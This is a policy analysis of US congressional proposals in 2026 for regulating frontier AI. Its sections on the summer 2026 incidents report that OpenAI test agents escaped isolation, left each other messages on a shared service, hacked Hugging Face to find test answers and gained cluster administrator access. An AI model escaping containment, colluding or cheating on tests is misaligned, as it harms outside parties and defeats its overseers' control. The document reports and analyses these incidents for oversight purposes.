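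The bill's biggest problem is that it would probably outlaw models already in use. Reason notes that the sponsors' press release described today's models as able to hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the bill's list of banned precursor traits. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he hopes AI will bring medical breakthroughs. He may be right about the pause, but the ban on precursor traits is separate, and his response does not address the objection to it.

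A supporter could reply that companies should remove dangerous abilities from their models under the new department's supervision. This would be hard without losing useful abilities, because the skills that help a criminal break into a water plant also help the utility find the plant's flaws.

The phrase "could lead to" is also too vague for a criminal law. Better memory or faster chips could lead to superintelligence. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law because judges could not reliably tell which crimes presented "a serious potential risk" of injury. A prosecution that relied on one of the six listed traits would be less open to a vagueness challenge, but a trait such as deceiving people would still need a measurable definition.

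### Banning AI that builds better AI

Casar has since suggested a narrower bill on recursive self-improvement (RSI). He posted "Ban RSI" in early November, a day after METR published its assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because researchers used AI. A few days later, Casar called a "skinny bill" on RSI a priority for the new Congress and said it might win Republican support. Sen. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, has also raised the idea.

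Rep. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, was planning a similar ban in September. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that his Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist.

A narrower law would be easier to defend because it would leave most uses of AI alone, but its sponsors would still have to define what it banned. According to Reason, the Sanders–Casar bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. A ban on every model that can automate research would probably cover today's models. Banning only research without human involvement would avoid that, but a company might comply by having an engineer click "approve" before each experiment.

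Congress could instead require people to do a minimum share of the work. Suppose that people must do a fraction h of the research at their usual speed, where h is measured by how long the work took before AI. Even if AI did everything else instantly,

maximum speedup = 1/h

Research could go up to ten times as fast if people did 10% of the work, and at most twice as fast if they did half. So a rule that required only some human involvement would allow a very large acceleration. Inspectors would also struggle to enforce a minimum human share, because companies could divide up the work in different ways. The SAFE AI Act would allow limits on how fast a company's models may improve. Such limits avoid this problem, but officials would still have to measure the improvement.

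### Free speech and the risk of losing ground to China

Companies might challenge any of these laws under the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That argument is strongest against a ban on publishing research or model weights, and weaker against an order to stop running a model, because that order would regulate what the software does.

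Courts would very likely accept preventing mass deaths as an important goal, and would then ask whether the law restricted much more speech than necessary. A temporary order based on evidence about one model would have a good chance of surviving, but a permanent ban on possessing any system with one listed trait would be less likely to survive, because it might criminalize researchers who had only downloaded a file to study it.

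A ban also raises the question of what China would do. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar has acknowledged that some in the industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The sponsors reply that their bill would direct the government to seek such agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence abroad. Khanna wants an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

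Recent evidence on whether China would agree is mixed. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Trump said on 20 November that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails", though China's account of their meeting gave little more detail. Earlier that week, the Communist Party's theory journal had warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. But the journal did not call for slowing down, and the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

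The objection is weak against an emergency order, which would stop one company's model for weeks or months while its American rivals kept working, but much stronger against a permanent ban that started before China agreed to anything. If Scholz is right about the likely outcome, though, being first to build superintelligence would not protect Americans from it. Congress could make a ban conditional on China accepting a similar one with inspections, but American companies could then keep developing superintelligence while the two governments negotiated.

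## September 2026: the case for binding federal oversight and the case against

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and hacked another company. In September, a researcher quit Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Dozens of members of Congress called for action, but President Trump called the alarm a hoax, and Congress passed no frontier AI law before the November election.

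### The incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI, the company responsible for the main incident, gives the fullest account of it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company says it was testing its models' hacking skills on isolated virtual computers, with reduced safeguards, and intended each agent to work alone and offline. Instead, agents left messages for one another in a shared software service and used flaws in that service to get onto the internet. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

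Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to do this. The company blames several habits that developed in training, including cheating and almost never giving up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Some agents refused to join in, and one wrote that the hacking was "clearly unethical".

An OpenAI team had noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not realize how serious these were. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, eight days after the break-in and three days after Hugging Face made it public. Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew who the attacker was, according to Booth (2026) in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*.

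Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI checking part of this account. They found that around 1,200 agents used the message board and around 700 took part in the attack, according to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that the inquiry covered only 26 June to 13 July. That period excludes the early signs in May and most of OpenAI's response.

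The public knows less about the other incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had got into real computer systems during tests, and Reuters lists Meta among the developers whose models accessed or tried to access outside systems. On 4 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had also hacked a German website in May and used it as a message board. According to *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026), OpenAI officials had reportedly known about the hack for weeks without disclosing it.

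Despite OpenAI's first repairs, its agents escaped again on the weekend of 19 September, and the company paused training a second time (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

### The warnings from inside the companies

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

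Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, said this could happen in the next few years.

These statements show what some well-informed people believe, but not how likely those beliefs are to be right. People who choose to work on AI safety were probably more worried than most to begin with. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he left, so money does not seem to have been his motive. Hubinger also admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). That admission deserves more weight than any forecast, because an employee in his position would know whether Anthropic had a plan.

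*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes an anonymous senior Democrat on one committee who said, "I think he's wrong," and added that extreme predictions usually hurt the credibility of the person making them.

Twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman in October about safety researchers OpenAI had fired. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), they asked him to protect whistleblowers and to keep the training pause in place until independent oversight existed. The firings alone do not prove that OpenAI punished anyone for speaking up.

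### The response in Washington

In mid-September posts, Trump called the warnings a hoax and a "sick conspiracy" and claimed that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson reached a similar conclusion in calmer terms. Roll Call reported that he told reporters on 15 September that AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate," and that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium on AI development. Few of the bills before Congress proposed a moratorium, and his answer did not address testing or incident reports.

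Other Republicans disagreed with the president. Rep. Anna Paulina Luna of Florida wanted a special session on AI. Sen. Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but thought the industry should write the first rules, some of which Congress could then make law.

The most serious negotiations were in the Senate, where Majority Leader John Thune and Sen. Amy Klobuchar were expanding their earlier work on AI with Sen. Ted Cruz. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. They had published no text by 14 September, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described terms that Reuters had learned from Senate aides and others close to the talks.

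The bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

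A power to block releases would go further than the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act. Cruz's work on such a bill is surprising after his campaign against state AI laws. But he said it was about catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, and a law limited to those would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models. Sen. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on Cruz's committee, who was not part of the talks, wanted more. She told the Senate that a federal system needed strong standards and "independent testing and real safeguards for the American people". She opposed preemption if the federal standard was weak. Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) treated such differences as a sign of trouble ahead. With 53 Republicans in the Senate, the bill would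 have needed at least seven Democratic votes to end debate, and Cantwell's opposition could have made those votes hard to get.

Thune himself was unsure whether the bill would get "any traction". Hashim and colleagues did not include it in their December list of serious bills.

On 16 September, 20 organizations wrote to Thune and Schumer. They ranged from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and the five people who signed individually included Malo Bourgon of MIRI. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), they asked for three things:

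- mandatory safety standards written by the government, not by AI companies
- independent evaluations of advanced models before internal use as well as before release
- a federal floor instead of preemption.

The groups wrote that it "should now be clear" that advanced AI presents catastrophic and plausibly existential risks. The summer's incidents support part of this claim, because they show that developers can lose control of agents that are good at hacking. But the damage was limited, and whether future models could cause human extinction depends on how much more capable they are and how well they are controlled. The reports about the German website better support the groups' complaint that companies had not been fully open about such incidents.

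### Where the companies stand

OpenAI has changed its position the most. In March 2025 it asked the White House for a voluntary partnership with the government that would also protect companies from state laws. By June 2026 it favored a national framework and a stronger CAISI, both of which it described in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). In August it asked California to add rules to SB 53. On 9 September, the day after Coxon's posts, it called for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation and urged Congress to act before adjourning.

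*The AI policy window is open* (Lehane, 2026) endorsed four California bills by name but no federal bill. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote only that the company expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". This commitment is weaker than it sounds, since OpenAI can decide later which bills meet that description. Lehane wanted the rules to cover a handful of well-funded laboratories and leave most open-weight models alone. OpenAI now agrees with the coalition on mandatory standards and independent assessment. Their remaining disagreement is probably over state law, since OpenAI treats state rules as a step toward a single national standard.

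Anthropic supported binding rules earlier. In June 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ten-year moratorium on state laws as too blunt and asked Congress for a national transparency standard instead. The company endorsed SB 53 that September.

Google told the White House in March 2025 that it wanted federal law to preempt state rules for frontier models. In its comments at the time, Meta emphasized open models, which it thought the country needed to compete with China. These comments are more than a year older than the FRONTIER Act, so they are a poor guide to what either company would accept now. Both companies belong to NetChoice, the trade group that found the audits in the June 2026 draft too aggressive. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a major investor in AI start-ups, has argued that Congress should punish harmful uses of AI and mostly leave model development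 alone.

### Harm to outsiders and hidden risks

One reason to regulate AI companies is that others bear some of the harm from their mistakes. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test but had to contain the attack. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power to help build cyber defenses, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Booth points out that similar behavior inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

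Suppose Larkspur, the invented company, could prevent $100 million a year in expected damage by spending $30 million to monitor its internal tests. If $90 million of the damage would fall on other people, monitoring would save Larkspur only $10 million, and a company that cared only about profit would not pay for it. The country would be $70 million better off if the law required it.

OpenAI's case fits this example only partly. The company already had software that monitors models' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. It later found that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI has not suggested that it skipped monitoring to save money, and it may have trusted the tests' isolation. A legal duty to monitor would have helped in either case.

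Outsiders also have trouble seeing these risks. The model most responsible for the attack was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so testers who examined only models due for release would have missed it. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, executives at other AI companies were demanding details about the hack that only OpenAI could provide. OpenAI published a detailed report a month later, but Platformer noted that no law required it to.

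Employees could fill some of this gap, but whistleblower laws rarely protect people who report dangers that are legal. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

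Even under a reporting law, much of what happened in June would have gone unreported, because OpenAI's own leaders did not understand what their agents were doing. A law would therefore have to require monitoring as well as reports. Lehane now accepts both, including a duty to notify outsiders promptly when a model has broken into their protected systems.

### Competition and voluntary promises

Coxon's main complaint was that OpenAI and Anthropic cared more about beating each other than about safety. They do face competitive pressure. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models it planned to release, which it said came at significant cost and delayed its research. A company that pauses alone may lose customers to one that does not. If every company paused, none would fall behind, but each would have to trust the others, and an agreement among rivals to delay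 products could violate antitrust law. A federal rule would solve both problems, at least among American companies.

OpenAI's two pauses show that a company can be cautious despite competition, but both came after an escape. Between the pauses, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Irwin says is harder to monitor than the company's earlier models.

Companies have also loosened their own safety rules to account for competition. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has let it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate, partly because it saw little use in stopping while others continued. Both decisions are understandable for a single company, and they are good evidence that voluntary limits will weaken when companies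 have the most to lose by keeping them.

Developers have kept some promises. In July, OpenAI promised a technical report on the attack, and it published the report in August. It told California's governor in August 2025 that it had committed to national security evaluations with CAISI (OpenAI's letter). The testing has continued. But in 2023 OpenAI also promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI, and it disbanded the team less than a year later. In 2025, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of "rewriting history" about its cautious release of an early model (Fortune, 2025). He thought the company was now inclined to release models unless there was overwhelming evidence of immediate danger.

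Outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept its commitments. After the July attack, some safety experts thought OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" level for hacking in the company's own framework, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. OpenAI later wrote that its Astra-class models "may" have such capabilities. A company that decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold can avoid breaking a commitment by interpreting the threshold generously. A law could give that decision to someone else, though the FRONTIER Act would mostly leave it with the developer.

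### Weapons and classified knowledge

A company can't fully judge whether its model helps with nuclear weapons, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. The same is true of some biological and chemical threats and of foreign governments' hacking methods. Republicans accept this argument for federal involvement more readily than any other, and it matches the subject of Cruz's bill.

It is a weaker argument for compulsion. In 2025 Anthropic and the Energy Department's nuclear security agency built a classifier to detect dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons without a law requiring it. A binding rule matters here mainly for a developer that refuses to cooperate. People also didn't need classified knowledge to see that agents should not have internet access during an offline test.

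### Are the risks too uncertain for rules?

Johnson thinks the industry's fears of human extinction are overstated. If he is right, Congress might impose expensive rules against a danger that never arrives and require tests that measure nothing useful.

Supporters can reply that a cheap rule does not need a certain danger. A rule is worth its cost if

reduction in yearly risk > yearly cost ÷ damage from a catastrophe

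If testing and monitoring cost developers a total of $200 million a year, and a catastrophe would cause $20 billion in damage, the rule would need to cut the yearly risk by 1 percentage point to break even. For a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, a cut of 0.02 percentage points would be enough. Uncertainty is also a reason to require incident reports, which would reduce it. Officials already have some evidence to start from, because METR has documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving at the major companies, according to The Decoder.

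This reply works well for testing and reporting, but it can also justify rules that don't work. When the harm is human extinction, even a tiny estimated reduction in risk is enough to justify almost any rule, including a useless one whose effect was estimated too optimistically. Supporters of an expensive rule therefore need evidence that it would work, and there is little such evidence for rules meant to prevent loss of control. After the Hugging Face attack, researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

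### Would rules help China?

How much the rules would slow Larkspur depends on whether they delay only a model's release or also its internal use. Suppose the government took 30 days to test each new model before release, and Larkspur finished three models a year. Larkspur could work on its next model during each review, so every product would reach customers a month late, but the delays would not add up. If the government also had to test each model before Larkspur used it internally, and Larkspur needed each model to build the next, the delays could add up to 90 days a year. Johnson's concern therefore applies much more strongly to testing before internal use, which is also the kind of testing most likely to have caught this summer's problem.

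Security rules could even protect the American lead. In July, OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. Skilled foreign spies might do the same and steal the weights of an unreleased model, and the company would then gain little from having trained it a few months faster.

Neither point answers the objection to a long pause or to a ban that applies only to Americans. Besides causing delays, rules could lead researchers or investors to move abroad, although the few companies with the largest computing clusters would find it hard to move quickly.

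### Would the companies or the president control the regulator?

Marcus warned the Senate in 2023 that rules could keep small competitors out. Fortune's August report on OpenAI's request for a stronger SB 53 raised a similar concern, that OpenAI might want a "regulatory moat". Lehane's proposal to cover only the few companies at the frontier partly addresses this concern, as do the thresholds in the FRONTIER Act.

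Thresholds do not address Hawley's objection that companies end up controlling their regulators. Only a few organizations employ people who can test a frontier model, so officials may have worked for the companies they oversee or hope to work for them later. Congress could require published findings and a waiting period before officials take jobs in the industry, but the waiting period would also make it harder to hire experts. Even a partly captured regulator could still be an improvement on the current situation, in which, as Lehane himself wrote, "frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks."

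A president could also misuse the power to block models, but a statute with safeguards like those in the FRONTIER Act would constrain him more than the current informal arrangements do. The Senate negotiators planned to allow court challenges. A president who considered AI risk a hoax might instead barely use the power, and companies could then advertise their models as federally approved after very little testing.

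### Could lawsuits and existing agencies do the job?

Companies already have reasons to be careful. People harmed by a model can sue for negligence, prosecutors can charge hackers, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers about safety. These remedies need no new agency, and they apply only when someone has done something wrong.

Criminal law is hard to apply to AI agents, however. The security expert Marcus Hutchins says in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking is a crime when someone does it knowingly, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. Lawsuits do not need proof of intent, but a company cannot pay more than it is worth. If Larkspur were worth $50 billion and its model caused $500 billion in damage, it could pay at most a tenth of that, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it too little reason to prevent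 the largest disasters. Victims also have to learn which company harmed them, and Hugging Face learned that only when OpenAI told it.

Liability would still be a useful addition to regulation, especially for smaller harms that a company can afford to pay for. It also seems to worry developers. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* reported that OpenAI supported a state bill in April 2026 to limit liability for catastrophic harm. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that a House Democrat proposed a draft in October that would make it easier to sue AI developers.

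### Institutional reform and resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue for taking AI seriously without expecting superintelligence to remake society. They also reject defending the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this ends in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

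The three want to reform institutions, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. A resilient water plant, for example, would have pumps that staff can run by hand and a quick way to repair software flaws. These precautions would help whether an attacker used Larkspur's model, a Chinese model or no AI. They would also help against attacks that use models below any compute threshold, and Congress could pay for them without first settling whether superintelligence is near.

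The Hugging Face attack gives this view some support, because Hugging Face's staff and AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI contacted them. But the attackers had already reached dozens of servers, and Hugging Face knows far more about AI than most hospitals or water utilities.

If organizations change slowly, as the argument assumes, they will also be slow to strengthen their defenses. A business has to reorganize its work before AI makes it much more productive, but OpenAI's agents attacked without any such reorganization. Resilience may therefore come too late for some threats, and it protects less against a new pathogen than against a software flaw that engineers can fix in a day. Federal testing could help, since a utility that learns before their release what the newest models can do has a better chance of preparing for them.

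## November and December 2026: proposals for the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, and the new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027. On 19 November, House members announced two plans for frontier AI: Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act and an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Both would let states keep stronger laws. President Trump, whose term runs until January 2029, has said he doesn't want that.

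### What the election changed

The majority party chooses the committee chairs, who decide which bills get hearings and votes. In the Senate, Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee, which handles most frontier AI bills. Her support for independent testing will matter much more than it did in September, when she wasn't part of the main negotiations. In the House, the FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Frank Pallone of New Jersey and Zoe Lofgren of California have led the Democrats on those committees in this Congress, and the senior Democrat on a committee usually becomes chair when Democrats win the majority.

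Democrats' new Senate majority is larger than the one Republicans have now. In a letter released by Sen. Hickenlooper's office (2026), the Colorado Democrat wrote that his party could hold as many as 56 seats, after wins in states such as Kansas, Mississippi and Texas. With 56 votes, Democrats would need four Republicans to end debate on a bill, whereas Republicans would have needed seven Democrats in September.

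Overriding a veto would take 67 senators, or 11 Republicans if every Democrat voted yes. This makes the veto a much bigger obstacle than the filibuster. If 11 Republicans were willing to defy Trump over an AI bill, finding four to end debate would be easy. If Trump supported the bill, at least four would probably vote for it. Abolishing the filibuster would mainly help a bill that Trump would sign but nearly all Republican senators opposed, and such a bill is hard to imagine.

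Without Trump's approval, Democrats can hold hearings and subpoena companies' records, including the internal messages that would show when OpenAI learned of its agents' hacking. They will also write the first versions of the annual spending bills, which could give CAISI more staff. Trump would have to sign those bills, but refusing would risk shutting down parts of the government.

### Polls and campaign money

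A Quinnipiac poll found that 91% of Americans think the country should set safety guardrails for AI, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). In the same poll, 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies, and more than half thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives.

Newsweek gives neither the exact question nor the number of people surveyed. The number hardly matters with a result this lopsided, since even 500 respondents would give a margin of error of only about 3 percentage points. The wording matters more because "guardrails" could mean age checks for chatbots, incident reports or the Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence, and someone who wanted any of these could say yes. The poll is good evidence that voters want some regulation, but it gives little indication of which bill they would choose.

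It also doesn't show how many people vote on the issue. Sanders told CNN that AI had become a major campaign issue across the country, but Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) write in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that it was rarely the headline issue, although they think the election may prove a turning point for the industry. A member who voted against an AI bill might lose few votes over it, at least until another serious incident.

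Both sides of the debate raised a lot of money. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, whose founders include Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). These are early commitments, not campaign totals. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, judged that the industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well. That is weak evidence of how much the money mattered, because a group that backed Democrats in a Democratic year would look successful whatever it spent.

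Rep. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving Congress, doubts the new majority will be any different. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would take part in the coming legislative debate, Massie replied that technology executives write the laws meant to regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote. His complaint also applies to companies that favor regulation, such as Anthropic, which could gain from rules that suit its practices.

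### Trahan's revisions to the FRONTIER Act

Trahan had called the July bill "the strongest frontier AI safety legislation ever introduced", according to Capitol Releases. Her revision would strengthen it considerably. Some important details are still open because the announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, introduced only a section-by-section summary, with the full text to follow. The revision makes five main changes.

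**A federal floor.** The July bill would have barred state rules well before the federal duties meant to replace them took effect. The revision makes those duties a floor, so states could enforce their present laws until the federal duties begin and pass stronger ones later. This also removes the danger that a court would read the July bill's bar too broadly.

**Government assignment of evaluators.** Under the July bill, the largest developers would choose their own verifiers. If the government chose them instead, a developer couldn't reward a lenient verifier with more business or drop a strict one.

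Some experimental evidence supports this change. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. Because the study changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from assignment alone. Checking a verifier's opinion about loss of control would also be much harder than remeasuring a factory's emissions.

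Congress has considered a similar reform before. In 2010 the Senate voted 64–35 to have a government board assign rating agencies to certain financial products, in response to the agencies' failures before the financial crisis. The final law only ordered a study, and regulators never set up the system. Trahan's version could also meet resistance, since developers may say that an assigned evaluator could be slow or careless with trade secrets. The bill could address many of these objections by letting a developer reject an evaluator for a stated reason, such as a conflict of interest.

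**Orders to correct specific failings.** *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the July bill, complained that the government would see a lot but could "only act on large events". Under the revision, if the invented company Larkspur refused to extend its safeguards to a product its verifier had flagged, officials could order it to fix that product while it kept selling the others.

This may be the most useful of the five changes, because officials would probably use a limited power more readily than the power to suspend a model. Its strength will depend on what the government must prove, how quickly a company must comply and whether the company can delay the order in court.

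**Wider incident reporting.** The July bill did not require reports of failures in a model's safeguards, so Larkspur could have stayed silent about a jailbreak that worked on every product it sold. The final list of incidents will determine how much of this gap the revision closes. Officials could limit trivial reports by requiring prompt reports only for jailbreaks that give access to dangerous abilities, and a monthly count of the rest.

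**An Office of AI Security.** *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* had pointed out that the July bill hardly described the job of its new under secretary. The revision would create an office to do the work. A named office is easier for Congress to fund and question, though it will achieve little without money and experts.

These changes do not resolve every complaint about the July bill. ARI objected that employees had no way to report violations of the new rules, and King wanted officials to be able to lower the compute threshold. The full text could still address both.

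It isn't clear whether Obernolte supports the revision. He was the July bill's lead sponsor, but the November announcement describes the update as Trahan's. He has an obvious reason to object, because a floor would allow a patchwork of state regulations, which the lawmakers' July summary said uniform national standards would avoid, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

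The change makes sense for Trahan within her own party. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI had refused to back the June draft, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". One of them was Lieu, who sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. But the original bargain gave Republicans limits on state law in return for federal duties, and the revision drops those limits while keeping the duties. Unless Obernolte or another Republican joins her, the revision may be easier to pass in the House than the July bill but harder to get past the president.

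### The SAFE AI Act

Rep. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, is the sponsor of the other plan of 19 November, which she wrote with two Democrats, Jacobs and Rep. Don Beyer of Virginia. The outline would require developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their models. In her office's announcement, Jacobs promised civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger".

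Maloy described the bill in terms that other Republicans might accept. She said companies should show that they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, and that the bill would give them clear rules, bring in outsiders to check their work and let Utah set its own safeguards. Her support shows that a federal floor can appeal to conservatives who care about states' rights as well as Democrats who want stricter rules.

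The sponsors have since moved from an outline to a discussion draft, which goes further than Maloy indicated. It would put government evaluators inside companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still asking experts and the relevant committees for advice, so the terms could change before a member introduces the bill.

The table compares the two plans. "Open" marks points on Trahan's side that depend on her full text.

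| | Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Section-by-section summary | Outline, then a discussion draft |
| State laws | States may require more | States may require more |
| Who examines the developer | Evaluators that the government assigns; open who pays them | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Power short of an emergency | Orders to correct specific failings; open how a company can appeal | Blocking a release; limiting how fast a company's models gain in capability |
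| Incident reports | More kinds than in July; open which ones | Required; the list may change before introduction |
| Emergency power | In the July bill, suspension for an imminent catastrophic risk; open whether this changes | For a serious and immediate danger |
| Penalties | In the July bill, usually up to $1 million per violation per day; open whether this changes | Civil penalties; amounts may change before introduction |
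| Federal office | A new Office of AI Security | The Commerce Department, including CAISI |
| Start | Open | After 18 months for most of the bill |

The plans differ most over a model that passes every procedural check but still looks dangerous. Under the SAFE AI Act, an official could keep it off the market. Under Trahan's plan, as far as its terms are known, the government could order repairs, but the company would still be the first to decide whether to release the model. A repair order might have much the same effect as blocking the release if the company had to make the repairs beforehand.

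The sponsors could combine the two plans fairly easily. Trahan's correction orders would add a useful middle step to the SAFE AI Act, which might otherwise leave officials to choose between blocking a model and doing nothing. Trahan also sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee, where a combined bill would probably start.

### Disputes over new committees

Senators also disagree about which committee should write the law. AI affects the work of every standing committee in the Senate, so a broad bill could go through several. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported on 20 November that Senate Democrats were debating how best to establish guardrails quickly.

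Hickenlooper and Sen. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, want a select committee, which the Senate creates for a particular subject. In his letter, Hickenlooper says it should have "the power and resources" to keep pace with the technology and should complement the existing committees. Sen. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, prefers a joint committee with members from both chambers. Sen. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has a similar idea modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created in 1946.

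The choice matters because many select and joint committees can only investigate and advise. The atomic energy committee could also send bills to the floor of both chambers, and its members built up expertise that few others in Congress had. But critics came to see it as too close to the nuclear industry and the agency it oversaw, and Congress abolished it in 1977. An AI committee with the same powers could move a bill faster than several rival committees, but companies could also focus their lobbying on its members.

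Cruz and Sen. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, have objected to creating a new committee. Both are senior members of existing committees that could lose some authority over AI, but there are good reasons to share their doubts. Party leaders would need time to agree on members, staff and powers. A committee without the power to send bills to the floor would also add another round of hearings before the Commerce Committee began its work. The Senate spent much of 2023 on Schumer's AI forums and then handed the subject back to its committees. Since Cantwell's committee can start in January, a select committee would be more useful for investigating incidents than for writing the first bill.

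Van Hollen also wants to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress its own technical advice from 1972 until 1995, when Congress stopped funding it. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen the office just by funding it. The office could help members judge claims from companies and the administration, and it would not compete with any committee.

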